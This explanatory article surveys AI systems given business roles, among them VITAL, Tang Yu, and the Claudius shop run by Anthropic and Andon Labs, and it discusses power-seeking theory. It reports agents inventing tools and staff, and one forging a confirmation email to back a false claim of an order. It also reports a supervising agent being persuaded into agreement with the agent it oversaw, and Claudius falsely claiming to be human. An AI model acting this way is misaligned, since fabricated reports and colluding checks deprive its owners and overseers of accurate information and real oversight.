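# Experiments placing AI in executive and business-owner roles

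## What does it mean to put an AI in charge of a business?

Since 2014, companies and researchers have placed artificial intelligence (AI) systems in business leadership roles that people normally fill. AI systems have held a board seat and a chief executive's title, and they have run an office shop, a retail store, a café and many simulated firms. Their duties varied widely. In some cases, a company announced a title for a program and said little about its work. In others, researchers gave a program a starting balance and told it to make money. These cases all raise the question of whether people can trust current AI systems with a goal as open-ended as making money.

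### Models, agents and the software around them

Most of the recent experiments use a large language model, a program that has learned to interpret and produce language from a very large amount of text. Such a model picks up patterns from examples, unlike ordinary software, whose rules people write by hand (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A shop owner therefore cannot open the program and read its pricing policy.

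A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model that takes actions through tools such as email, a browser or a payment card, and decides its own next step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says agents differ from earlier language models in that "they can act", with direct effects on the systems they connect to.

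The AI model works in a loop with the software around it. The software sends the model text containing its instructions, a record of what has happened so far and any new message, such as a customer's complaint. The model replies with text that may include a request to use a tool, such as one that sends an email or changes a price. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model, which chooses its next step. The loop can continue for weeks.

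An owner would normally write the goal of the business in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at one time. A shop that trades for months produces more emails and receipts than the window can hold, so Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment with an AI-run office shop, included note-keeping tools. These tools are part of the scaffold, the software around a model, which includes its tools, notes, reminders, procedures and supervising agents. A model may do well with one scaffold and badly with another, so a good or bad business result applies to the model and scaffold together.

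### One fridge, two instructions

A bounded task has a defined end and limited means. For example, an agent that restocks an office drinks fridge might be able to read the stock count, email a supplier and pay by card. Its system prompt contains one instruction, to reorder cola when fewer than five cans remain. When the count drops to four, the agent emails the supplier and pays. Once the cans arrive, the job is over until the count drops again. Anyone can check whether the agent did the job properly, and a few lines of ordinary code would do it just as well.

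Now the owner changes the line to "maximise profit". The agent still has the same fridge, card and email account, but the stock count no longer determines what it should do, because it now also decides whether to sell cola at all. The instruction doesn't specify or rule out any particular way of making money. The agent may replace cola with energy drinks or phone chargers if those earn more. It may switch to a cheaper supplier or play two wholesalers off against each other. If there is a kiosk downstairs, the agent could undercut it until it closes, or press the wholesaler to stop serving it. It could also write to the kiosk's owner and propose that both charge the same. Such an agreement between competitors is price-fixing, which is illegal in most countries. The agent could also put a second fridge on the next floor, then borrow money for fifty more.

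"Maximise profit" is an open-ended goal because no amount of money completes it. A human manager given this instruction fills the gaps with law, custom and a sense of what the owner would tolerate. An owner who gives it to an AI has to find out how the AI fills them. Real instructions often fall between the two versions of the fridge example. For example, Anthropic told its shopkeeping model "to generate profits" but also named the machine to stock and warned against oversized orders.

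### Good enough, or as much as possible

Economists had a version of this distinction long before language models. The theory of the time assumed that a person can rank every possible outcome and calculate which action leads to the best one. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), saw no evidence that people perform such calculations in any complex choice. He proposed a simpler rule, in which the chooser values each outcome at 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it is not, then looks for an action that is sure to yield a 1. Simon soon afterwards called this satisficing.

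Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. A rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon replied that offers often come one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Settling for an acceptable option also saves a lot of work. In two chess positions Simon tried, a sequence of sixteen moves allowed roughly 10²⁴ legal continuations, but a player looking for a "good" move rather than the "best" one needed to examine fewer than 100.

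If the agent running the fridge is told to "maximise profit", a higher weekly profit is always better, so $5,001 beats $5,000. Under the goal "earn at least $50 a week", all profits of $50 or more count equally, and the agent gains nothing by continuing once it has safely reached $50.

The threshold can move, however. Simon called it the aspiration level and suggested that it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. An owner whose fridge easily makes a $50 profit every week will probably ask for $80. A satisficing goal therefore stays modest only while the person who sets the threshold doesn't raise it. If the agent is allowed to raise its own threshold, satisficing differs little from maximising.

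### Why safety researchers care

More money and influence are useful for almost any open-ended goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, illustrates this with a robot whose only aim is to win as many games of chess as possible. The robot could use money to pay for chess books and tutors, and more computing power to improve its search for moves, so it has reason to acquire both. It also has reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it would then win no more games. It needs neither greed nor a fear of death to act this way. If the goal is profit, the reason to acquire money is more direct, because money is the goal as well as a means to it. An agent that only has to reorder cola, by contrast, has no use for more money once the cola is restocked.

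Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized and proved part of this intuition in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, mathematical models in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards along the way. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. Many environments in which the agent can be shut down have these symmetries. Roughly, shutdown leaves the agent in one state permanently, while staying on keeps many states within reach, so the best outcome for a randomly chosen goal is more likely to be among those many states.

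It is unclear how far these arguments apply to a language model with a payment card. Omohundro's robot perfectly maximises a single number, and the theorem concerns optimal policies, meaning the best possible behaviour for a given reward. Neither describes a model that learned from human writing and that its developers then trained to be helpful. Omohundro also defined the drives as tendencies that operate "unless something explicitly contradicts them", and a developer can try to supply that contradiction. The arguments establish where the pressure towards such behaviour comes from, but experiments are needed to find out whether a given model behaves that way.

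A clear end point is not enough to make a task safe either. If the fridge agent has to make as sure as possible that the cola never runs out, it might fill a warehouse with cans, because each extra can makes a shortage slightly less likely. Simon's rule allows this, since the warehouse plan is also "satisfactory". The definition of a bounded task therefore includes limited means.

Developers have tried to write such limits down. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, requires an agreed "scope of autonomy" for multi-step work. The scope covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, how much time and money it may spend, and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user wants a business trip to London, and the model proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit before booking anything. Every scope must also include a shutdown timer, after which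 the model does nothing more until somebody confirms a new scope. The document also forbids acquiring resources unless the instructions explicitly authorise it.

A profit goal is hard to fit into this scheme. Earning money is a way of acquiring resources, so an owner who asks for profit has presumably authorised some resource acquisition. But the owner would have to specify whether that includes taking out a loan or buying a competitor.

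### What a job title can hide

A company can call a program its chief executive and let it do almost nothing, or give it no title at all and let it run the shop. Five questions bring out the difference:

1. Who sets the goal?
2. Which decisions does the AI make?
3. What money does it control?
4. Who can overrule it?
5. Who answers in law?

A human chief executive usually helps set the company's targets, whereas an AI agent normally gets its goal from a system prompt that somebody else wrote and can rewrite overnight. A program that ranks ten suppliers for a manager to choose from is giving advice, whatever its title, while one that signs the order is deciding. Between these is what engineers call a human in the loop, where a person reviews and approves each action before it happens. Financial authority is easier to define, and depends on whether the AI has a card with a $50 limit or access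 to the company's bank account, whether it can borrow, and who covers its losses.

An owner may have the formal power to cancel an agent's orders but in practice never look at them. Bengio and colleagues use the term automation bias for people's tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny, and OpenAI warns that a model that asks for confirmation of every trivial step may train its user to click "yes" to everything. To judge how much an AI was in charge, readers therefore need to know how often people stepped in, and over which decisions.

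Under current United States law, AI systems are not legal persons with rights and duties of their own, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, though it remains unsettled whether the law should treat them as products, services or something else. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, which governs many of the largest American companies, requires that each director "be a natural person", that is, a human being, so an AI "board member" of a Delaware corporation is not legally a director. But the same section says the business is managed "by or under the direction of" the board, which seems to let directors pass daily decisions to an AI while they remain responsible for the company.

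Some legislators want to go further. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, and at least six other states have considered similar bills, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), which criticises such laws as premature and too categorical. A bill before the Ohio General Assembly, still pending in June 2026, would bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers of any company and void any such appointment. The ban would cover chief executives as well as board members, but it would not stop a shop from letting an AI agent set its prices.

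### Three kinds of evidence

An appointment is a company's announcement that an AI holds a named office, whatever the AI does in practice. The best-known cases are VITAL, which a Hong Kong investment firm said in 2014 had joined its board, and Tang Yu, which a Chinese games company named as chief executive of a subsidiary in 2022. An appointment is good evidence that a company wanted to be associated with AI, but poor evidence of what the AI can do unless the company also discloses which decisions the AI made and who could reverse them. A later rise in profits or the share price does not show what the AI can do either, because the human staff were still at work and nobody knows how the company would have fared without the AI.

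In a real-business trial, an agent runs a business with real money, goods and customers. Customers haggle and try to trick it, deliveries come late, and the trial's designers cannot foresee all of this. One trial is enough to show that a certain success or failure can happen, but not how often, since most trials involve one shop and one run, and nobody can replay the same month with a different model. The customers may also be unusual, particularly if they work for the company running the experiment. Anthropic declined to predict the future economy from one strange episode in its shop. The profit figure means little unless readers know how much unpaid help people gave.

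A simulation is a software model of a business in which an agent makes the decisions and no real money is involved. Researchers can run it hundreds of times, give several models the same starting position and compare them with a rule-based baseline, a fixed business policy that uses no language model. They can also tempt a model to cheat simulated customers, so no real customers are harmed. Because researchers can repeat the test on each new model, simulations are the best of the three for measuring how fast performance is changing.

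The weakness of simulations is that their designers decide in advance how customers and suppliers behave, so a model may do well by exploiting a quirk of the program that no real market shares. Bengio and colleagues describe a general "evaluation gap", in which AI systems often do better in controlled tests than in real conditions. They also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Simulation awareness, a model's stated belief that it is in a test and not the real world, makes results harder to interpret. A model may lie to a simulated supplier because it is treating the exchange as a game, even though it would not lie to a real one. It may also behave well because it has concluded that researchers are watching.

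## What did the appointed AI board member and AI chief executive actually do?

On 13 May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures (DKV), a Hong Kong venture capital firm, announced that it had accepted a computer program called VITAL as an equal member of its board, as Governance Intelligence reported in *Appointing AI to your board* (2014). In 2022 the Chinese games company NetDragon gave a chief executive's title to an animated figure called Tang Yu. Both companies later described narrower jobs than the titles suggest.

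### VITAL at Deep Knowledge Ventures

DKV invested in companies working on age-related diseases and regenerative medicine. The British company Aging Analytics built VITAL, short for Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences, and licensed it to DKV, according to Gizmodo's *Venture Capital Firm Appoints Machine Intelligence As Board Member*. The program took in data on a candidate company's financing, clinical trials, intellectual property and earlier funding rounds, according to Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board*. It compared these with historical data on other life-science companies and recommended whether to invest. DKV's senior partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, described it as a way to automate much of the firm's due diligence, the checks it makes before investing.

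By the time of the announcement, DKV had used VITAL in two investments. One was in Insilico Medicine, a Baltimore company that develops computer methods for finding drugs. The other was in Insilico's partner Pathway Pharmaceuticals, whose software helps select cancer therapies. Business Insider pointed out that both companies did work somewhat similar to VITAL's.

Charles Groome of DKV told Business Insider that VITAL was "not what you'd call AI at this stage". He also said that part of the aim was to draw attention to the plan to develop it into an independent decision maker. DKV hoped the program would one day allocate a portfolio by itself, but in 2014 it produced analysis and people invested the money, so it was not an agent in the sense used here.

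### What a vote on the board meant

Early reports disagreed about whether VITAL had a vote. Business Insider wrote that VITAL was the board's sixth member and voted on investments like the others. Gizmodo wrote that DKV expected to give the program an equal vote eventually, which implies that it did not have one yet. Kaminskiy described a smaller role than either report did. When a reporter asked whether a group of humans and one computer would sit around a table, he answered, "No, don't take it literally." He said the investors would discuss VITAL's analysis before deciding. He called the program an equal member because they would treat its analysis as probably the most important opinion in the room.

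Three years later, Kaminskiy described VITAL's role more exactly in an interview in Appier's *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*. He said DKV treated VITAL as a board member "with observer status", and the human members had agreed to make no positive investment decision without its corroboration. A board observer normally follows the discussion but has no vote.

The rule Kaminskiy described gave VITAL more power to block a purchase than a sixth vote would have, but no power to start one. If all five human members wanted to buy a company and VITAL's analysis was unfavourable, the rule would stop the purchase, whereas an ordinary vote would approve it five to one. If the analysis was favourable but the humans were unconvinced, the purchase would not happen under either system. The humans had made the rule among themselves and could drop it at their next meeting.

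Alan Finkel, then Australia's Chief Scientist, retold the story to a conference of company directors five years after the launch. In AICD's *Alan Finkel AO on robo-directors and artificial general intelligence*, he says that VITAL was "not legally allowed to be a director" but was "effectively something better", because it held a veto, and that it also voted at the board table. The veto matches Kaminskiy's description but the vote does not, and Finkel was describing another firm's boardroom at second hand.

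### Did VITAL make better decisions than its colleagues?

In the 2017 interview, Kaminskiy said that without VITAL the fund would have failed because it would have invested in "overhyped projects". *At the crossroads of people and technology* (Landenberger, 2019) reported that by August 2019 DKV credited VITAL with making better decisions than the human board members.

Kaminskiy explained how the program might have helped. DKV's analysts had looked for features that made a biotechnology company likely to succeed and found none, but after analysing thousands of companies they found features that were good at predicting failure. VITAL used more than 50 such measures to assess risk. A tool that recognises bad investments but not good ones is useful for vetoing investments but not much use for choosing them, so the board's rule made some sense.

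Predicting failure is easy in a field where nearly everything fails, though. Kaminskiy said around 96% of drugs do not complete clinical trials successfully, so a program that rejected every drug would be right about 96% of the time but would never make its owner any money. Recognizing the drugs that will succeed is harder. To judge whether VITAL could do this, an outsider would need the returns on the companies it approved and a list of the companies it rejected, with what became of them. The 2014, 2017 and 2019 accounts contain no such list.

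The fund's returns also can't show whether VITAL picked investments better than the humans did. Every completed investment needed approval from both, so a good result is equally good evidence for each. The useful comparison is in the cases where the humans wanted to invest and VITAL's analysis stopped them. To learn who had been right, DKV would have had to follow companies it had not invested in.

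In 2017 Kaminskiy said that DKV had begun as a traditional biotechnology fund and had shifted its whole focus to longevity companies, which try to counter the effects of ageing, because of VITAL's findings. But Gizmodo had already described DKV in 2014 as a fund for age-related diseases and regenerative medicine. If VITAL prompted the change, much of its influence probably came before it joined the board.

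Kaminskiy promised a successor, VITAL 2.0, for the second half of 2017. It would draw on scientific literature, grants, patent applications, clinical trials and the biographies of a company's staff. Finkel still described it as "waiting in the wings" about two years later. Kaminskiy, VITAL's main advocate, did not think that AI would fully replace human directors. He expected "intelligent corporations" that combined people with machines to start appearing between 2018 and 2020.

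### Tang Yu at NetDragon

In August 2022, NetDragon Websoft, a games and education company listed in Hong Kong, named Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary, Fujian NetDragon Websoft. The company called Tang Yu an "AI-powered virtual humanoid robot", meaning a realistic three-dimensional figure on a screen with software behind it, not a physical robot. The appointment came a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so NetDragon was not announcing a chief executive based on today's language models.

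According to the press release quoted in ThePrint's *Can AI make good CEOs?*, NetDragon said that Tang Yu would streamline the flow of work, improve the quality of tasks and speed up their execution. It would also improve risk management and serve as a "real-time data hub and analytical tool" to support daily decisions. NetDragon also expected it to help develop talent and keep the workplace fair. Most of this is advice and administration, but the business newsletter The Hustle reported that Tang Yu had all the typical duties of a company figurehead, including making leadership decisions. Cheng (2022), in *AI-powered 'boss', staff getting along thanks to HK-listed enterprise*, pictured the new boss on a Monday morning, discussing problems with staff in the United States and Russia.

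The word "rotating" narrows the role further, since in a rotating system several executives take turns in the top post. The telecoms company Huawei made the practice well known in China by giving its senior executives six-month turns. In 2024, two years after the appointment, NetDragon still used the title for Tang Yu but limited it to "organizational affairs and strategic execution", which sounds closer to the job of a head of administration than to that of the person who decides which games to make.

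The fullest description of the work is in the same 2024 statement, in which NetDragon celebrated an industry award for "China's Best Virtual Employee". According to the statement, Tang Yu started as a vice president in 2018. By 2024 Tang Yu nominally led a team of "AI employees" that handled document approvals, tracked projects, evaluated staff performance and gave training on company systems and culture. NetDragon credited the team with processing over 300,000 approval forms, issuing nearly 500,000 reminders and warnings, and mentoring over 40,000 colleagues a year.

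The last figure presumably counts training sessions or exchanges with a chatbot. It cannot be a count of people, because the whole group had 4,593 employees at the end of 2024 and Tang Yu's team would have had to mentor each of them almost nine times. The approvals are more interesting, because approving something is a decision. But NetDragon did not say whether the forms were requests for a day's leave or for million-yuan contracts. It also did not say how many were refused, or how often a person reviewed or reversed the result. Software that approves every form that meets a written rule could process 300,000 of them without any judgement.

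Performance evaluation affects people more directly, since someone with a poor score may lose a bonus or a job. Again, NetDragon did not explain whether the software set the score or collected data for a manager who set it, so it is unclear whether Tang Yu's team had authority over staff or did administrative work for their managers.

The company's financial filings are clearer about who was in charge. NetDragon's results announcement for 2025, *截至二零二五年十二月三十一日止年度末期業績公佈*, lists nine directors, all human. Five are executive directors, including the chairman, Liu Dejian, who was also chairman when Tang Yu got the title. Accounting rules require a listed company to identify the "chief operating decision maker" who allocates resources and assesses how each part of the business is doing, and NetDragon gives that role to its executive directors. Liu Dejian and another executive director, Liu Luyuan,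 act together as shareholders and have a combined interest in 40.73% of the shares.

Tang Yu does not appear in that announcement, although there are references to AI throughout. NetDragon reports that AI did 25% of the work on its games in 2025 and that it plans to raise this to 50% by the end of 2026. It cut research and development spending on games and applications by a third. The group's workforce fell from 4,593 to 3,061 in a year, partly through a redundancy programme, though the company also reduced its stakes in several subsidiaries. AI may well be changing NetDragon a great deal, but through production tools that human directors chose to buy and build, and that have no role in management.

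### Did the appointment raise the share price?

The best-known claim about Tang Yu concerns NetDragon's share price. Game World Observer's *NetDragon Websoft shares surge after appointing an AI CEO* (2023) said the appointment had eventually helped to raise it. According to ThePrint, the price rose by over 18% between August 2022 and February 2023, while the Hang Seng Index, which tracks the largest companies listed in Hong Kong, fell by 2.8%. Business Insider reported a smaller rise of 10% over six months and valued the company at about HK$9 billion.

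NetDragon had roughly 530 million shares, so that value works out at about HK$17 a share in early 2023. If the price had risen 10% over the previous six months, it would have started a little above HK$15. By August 2025, when NetDragon bought back some of its own shares, the price had fallen to between HK$10.35 and HK$10.71, almost 40% less than in early 2023. Dividends made up part of the difference for shareholders. NetDragon was still presenting Tang Yu as its rotating chief executive in 2024, so anyone who credits the appointment with the rise also has to account for the later fall.

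Comparing NetDragon's shares with the index cannot establish whether the appointment affected their price, even in the first six months. The Hang Seng tracks the average performance of large Hong Kong companies, and individual shares, particularly those of smaller companies, often move far from that average for company-specific reasons. Between August and October 2025, when NetDragon appointed no new robot, the price it paid to buy back its shares ranged from HK$10.35 to HK$13.00, a difference of 26%. A rise of 10% or 18% over half a year is unremarkable by comparison.

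Other news arrived in the same months. ETCentric's *Chinese Game Company Appoints AI CEO and Invests in AR* (2022) reported in early October that NetDragon had invested $40 million in Rokid, a maker of augmented-reality glasses. ChatGPT came out soon afterwards and may have made investors keener on any company associated with AI. The people who noticed the rise in NetDragon's shares also chose which period to measure after seeing the prices. If the shares had fallen, there would probably have been no article about them.

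Economists use a better method called an event study. They first estimate how a share's price usually moves with the market. Then they check whether it moved further than that relation predicts in the few days around an announcement, when little other news has had time to arrive. Even a clear jump would only show that investors liked the announcement. They might have expected good management from Tang Yu or just free publicity.

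The company's accounts measure its performance more directly. The figures below, in millions of yuan, come from the 2025 announcement and NetDragon's *Announcement of Final Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*.

| Year | Revenue | Operating profit | Profit attributable to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,101 | 821 | 550 |
| 2024 | 6,047 | 745 | 311 |
| 2025 | 4,475 | 280 | 151 |

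Revenue fell by 37% in two years, and profit attributable to shareholders fell by 73%. These falls should not be attributed to Tang Yu, and neither should the share price. Much of the lost revenue was at Mynd.ai, an overseas education business that sells classroom screens. Mynd.ai suffered from uncertain school budgets and sold its early-childhood education business in 2024. A one-off tax charge of 335 million yuan reduced profit in 2024, and cryptocurrency losses and redundancy costs reduced it in 2025.

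The games and applications business, the larger part of the group, did better than Mynd.ai but also shrank. Its revenue fell from 4,189 million yuan in 2023 to 3,276 million in 2025, and its core profit from 1,399 million to 897 million, with nearly all of that fall in 2024. The group's operating profit has since begun to recover, rising by 24.1% to 144 million yuan in the first half of 2026, according to a broker's note in 中金在线's *中信建投：网龙(00777)组织重塑与AI提效兑现 高股息筑底迎资产催化共振 维持“买入”评级* (2026), which attributed the increase to lower costs. AI tools probably produced some of those savings, but the accounts do not separate their effect from that of ordinary job cuts, or identify the effect of anything Tang Yu did.

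A fair test would assign AI chief executives to a random half of a group of similar subsidiaries. NetDragon appointed only one, Tang Yu, at its Fujian subsidiary, with no comparison group.

### Later appointments

Other companies have since given AI systems similar titles, with differing rights. The rum maker Dictador named a humanoid robot called Mika as its chief executive in 2022, though that title does not in itself carry a board vote. International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, made an AI system called Aiden Insight a non-voting board observer in 2024. Kazakhstan's national wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, appointed a system called SKAI as a voting director in October 2025, according to *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, an article on research at INSEAD and Wharton. By Kaminskiy's account, VITAL had no such vote. SKAI's vote may still change very little, because one vote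 decides a question only when the other directors are almost evenly split. Judging its influence would require knowing how often SKAI voted against the majority and how often its vote changed the result.

The article also cites a poll of 500 chief executives, 94% of whom believed that AI could offer better advice than at least one of their directors. A chief executive with just one weak director could agree with that. The poll also asked only about advice, and a chief executive can want an AI's opinion on every major decision without wanting to be bound by it.

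### Whether the law lets software hold the office

Finkel's remark that VITAL could not legally be a director fits Hong Kong's Companies Ordinance, which requires a private company to have at least one human director. Many private companies may appoint other companies to their remaining board seats, but a program is neither a human nor a company. Britain's Companies Act 2006 also requires at least one human director, and Delaware requires every director to be human. None of these rules prevents a board from consulting a program at every meeting or from promising not to invest against its advice.

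Tang Yu's post falls under a different law, because Fujian NetDragon is a mainland Chinese company. China's Company Law bars anyone without full capacity for civil conduct from serving as a director, supervisor or senior manager, a category that includes the general manager. Capacity for civil conduct is the ability to take on rights and duties through one's own acts. Chinese law recognises it in people and organisations, but not in software. Tang Yu therefore could not legally be the subsidiary's general manager, whatever title NetDragon used internally and in press releases.

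As in Delaware, none of this prevents human directors from letting an AI agent with no formal position make daily decisions. Anthropic did roughly that with its office shop, where the model had far more to decide than VITAL did.

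## What happened when Claude ran an office shop?

In spring 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and had recently published Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business. Andon's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, wanted to try the same thing with real goods and customers. They said in an interview for Latent Space's *Reality* that the first version took about three days to build because they reused the simulation's code and replaced the simulated parts.

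### The shop and the people behind it

The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic nicknamed the agent Claudius and told it that it owned the machine, that its task was to make a profit by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius decided what to sell, what to charge and when to reorder. It could search the web, change prices at the checkout and talk on Slack to its customers, nearly all Anthropic employees.

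People did all the physical work. Andon's staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee paid from the shop's money. They also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. Its email tool could not send real emails, so its messages to suppliers went to Andon's staff. Lewis-Kraus, in *What Is Claude?*, calls the email restriction a precaution taken for good reason. Backlund said in *Autonomous Organizations*, a 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, that the shop's bank balance was an entry in Andon's database and that a person checked any large purchase. The customers, goods and payments were real, but all of Claudius's attempts to deal with outside companies went through Andon's staff.

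Backlund had expected Claudius to study which snacks sold best and test them against each other. But one customer asked, as a joke, for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and Claudius got it. Dozens of people at the AI company then wanted a metal cube for their desks.

### How the shop lost money

Claudius did some of the job well. When a customer asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. It took up an employee's suggestion to accept pre-orders for unusual items, and it turned down requests for dangerous goods. But Anthropic's report on the month shows that it was a poor trader. One employee offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sold online for $15, and Claudius replied only that it would bear the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 a can next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and it carried on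 after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a type of mandarin. For a while it told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had invented.

Discounts lost the shop money more steadily. Claudius offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who by one employee's estimate made up 99% of its customers. They paid $3 for an item labeled $4, so the shop lost money whenever it sold them something it had marked up by less than a third. When an employee explained the problem, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Other customers talked it into new codes, then used them to renegotiate prices it had already quoted. According to Lewis-Kraus, one employee got 100% off.

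The shop lost the most money on tungsten cubes. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes had cost, so it sold them for less than it had paid. On one day in April, a burst of these sales cut the shop's net worth by 17%.

Andon's agents were also bad at keeping money in reserve. Petersson described one that tried to buy five items at about $500 each and got an error because it had only about $1,600. It bought three instead, leaving roughly $100 to run the business.

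Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. It also thought that better prompts and tools would fix many of its failures, and that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon".

### A day and a half as a human

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. Andon had no such employee, and when someone who did work there pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Backlund had been answering its formal business messages with short, casual ones, and Claudius complained to Andon's management about his unprofessional tone. It also said it had signed their contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*.

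The next morning Claudius made the claim to customers too, promising to deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, Claudius began emailing Anthropic's security team. Eventually it noticed that the date was 1 April. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with security that never took place, where it supposedly learned that someone had modified it to think it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave this explanation to its confused customers and went back to selling snacks. Petersson said the whole episode lasted more than 36 hours.

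Anthropic does not know what set off the episode. It probably lasted because an agent rereads its own record before each step, and a false line in that record looks much like a true one. Once Claudius had written that it attended a contract signing, it reread that claim each time it acted, which presumably made it seem plausible that it could also carry a drink across an office. Petersson guessed that the imaginary security meeting reversed this effect by adding notes that cancelled the earlier ones. The experiment also included some real deceptions that could have confused Claudius. For example, Anthropic had told it that it was using email when its messages were going through Slack.

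### The same faults in other offices

By the end of August 2025, Andon had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, and had tried six language models in them. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) reported total sales of just over $14,000 to more than 500 people. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon's staff stepped in regularly.

The most expensive incident began when an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 announced a happy hour with everything at $1. It accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also offered $50 of shop credit for $1, and a customer asked for a thousand of these credits. The agent let the customer pay the $1,000 bill out of the credit it was selling, so the customer got $49,000 to spend for nothing. When someone asked whether the happy hour was financially sound, the agent worked out that it had promised goods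 costing about $493,000 in return for $40. It asked Andon for advice and cancelled the orders.

Agents also made things up when pressed. One running on OpenAI's GPT-5 described an Amazon ordering tool that it did not have. When an Andon employee challenged it, it gave the tool a name and listed its settings. Another, running on a small OpenAI model called gpt-oss-20b, invented a pricing team with four named members. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution about an agent that falsely said it had placed an order. When Andon asked for proof, the agent wrote itself a fake confirmation email and forwarded it. Andon Labs said practically all the deception it found was of this kind, with the agent inventing whatever would satisfy the person asking.

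Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did this, so one company's training cannot be the only cause. Andon also had a machine at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Petersson found the Grok model there harder to trick and more like a salesman, but this was an impression that Andon had not measured.

### New tools, and a rule about looking things up

Over the rest of 2025, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. In its December account of the project's second phase, Anthropic said that it had not trained either model to run a shop, but that it and Andon had kept changing the software around them.

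Most of the changes addressed a specific fault from the spring. Claudius got a customer database, like those sales departments use, to track orders, suppliers and deliveries. Its inventory system now always showed what it had paid for each item, so it could see when a price was below cost. It could use a web browser to check prices and delivery times on suppliers' sites. It could also send customers a link to pay before it ordered, and set itself reminders. Andon split Claudius into parallel branches that shared some memory, because a single agent had been jumping between about ten conversations. A person still had to approve its purchases.

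One of the most useful changes was a simple instruction to look up prices and delivery times before answering product requests. In phase one, Claudius had replied at once with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Now prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes were realistic. Anthropic wrote that it had rediscovered the value of bureaucracy, because procedures give a business a memory that outlasts any one employee's. This matters even more for an agent than for a person, because Claudius could learn from an old mistake only if it was still in its notes or context window, whereas the instruction to check applied to every new request.

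Anthropic also added a second agent, Clothius, to design and order T-shirts, hats and other branded goods. Many of these sold at a decent profit, and the most popular was an Anthropic stress ball. Clothius even made money on some of the tungsten cubes. This became much easier after Andon bought a laser etching machine and engraved the cubes itself. Anthropic thought Clothius succeeded partly because the two agents had clearly separate jobs, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

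The business, which Claudius had named Vendings and Stuff, grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare, but Anthropic conceded that the shop could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

### Seymour Cash, chief executive

Claudius also got a boss, an agent named Seymour Cash. Andon's founders created it to stop Claudius from giving things away, and they wrote it a prompt that put profit above everything. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back in a private Slack channel. In one message Cash set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, banned margins below 50% and required its own approval for all financial decisions. The shop had taken $2,649.20, which left $12,350.80 to go, but Cash miscalculated the gap as $12,287.25.

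After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Cash refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius for lenient treatment of a customer, but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A 25% discount on a $4 drink costs the shop $1, while a refund costs it the whole $4, so Cash may have replaced small losses with bigger ones. These figures can't show whether Cash saved money overall, because they count transactions rather than dollars and a shop that sells more will also refund more. Anthropic suspected that the business had started to make money despite its chief executive.

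Backlund told Latent Space how Cash's supervision of Claudius failed. Cash would start out strict about profit margins. Claudius would reply that the customer was in a difficult situation and deserved a discount, and Cash would agree to make an exception. After enough of these exchanges, the two agents took the same position.

A second check helps only if it catches mistakes that the first one misses. Suppose Claudius grants one bad request in five, and its supervisor, Cash, also lets through one in five. If their errors are unrelated, one bad request in 25 gets past both, but if the same stories fool them both, the figure stays at one in five. Claudius and Cash ran on the same underlying model, so a story that persuaded one was likely to persuade the other. Cash also heard about customers through Claudius, which had already taken their side. A stock system that displays the purchase cost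 is a much simpler check, but a customer's story can't change what it displays.

The two agents sometimes talked all night. Anthropic's staff would come in to find that a discussion of business strategy had turned into messages about "eternal transcendence", full of capital letters and emojis. Petersson guessed that the agents' context filled up with each other's messages until little about the shop remained. Firmer prompts eventually stopped this.

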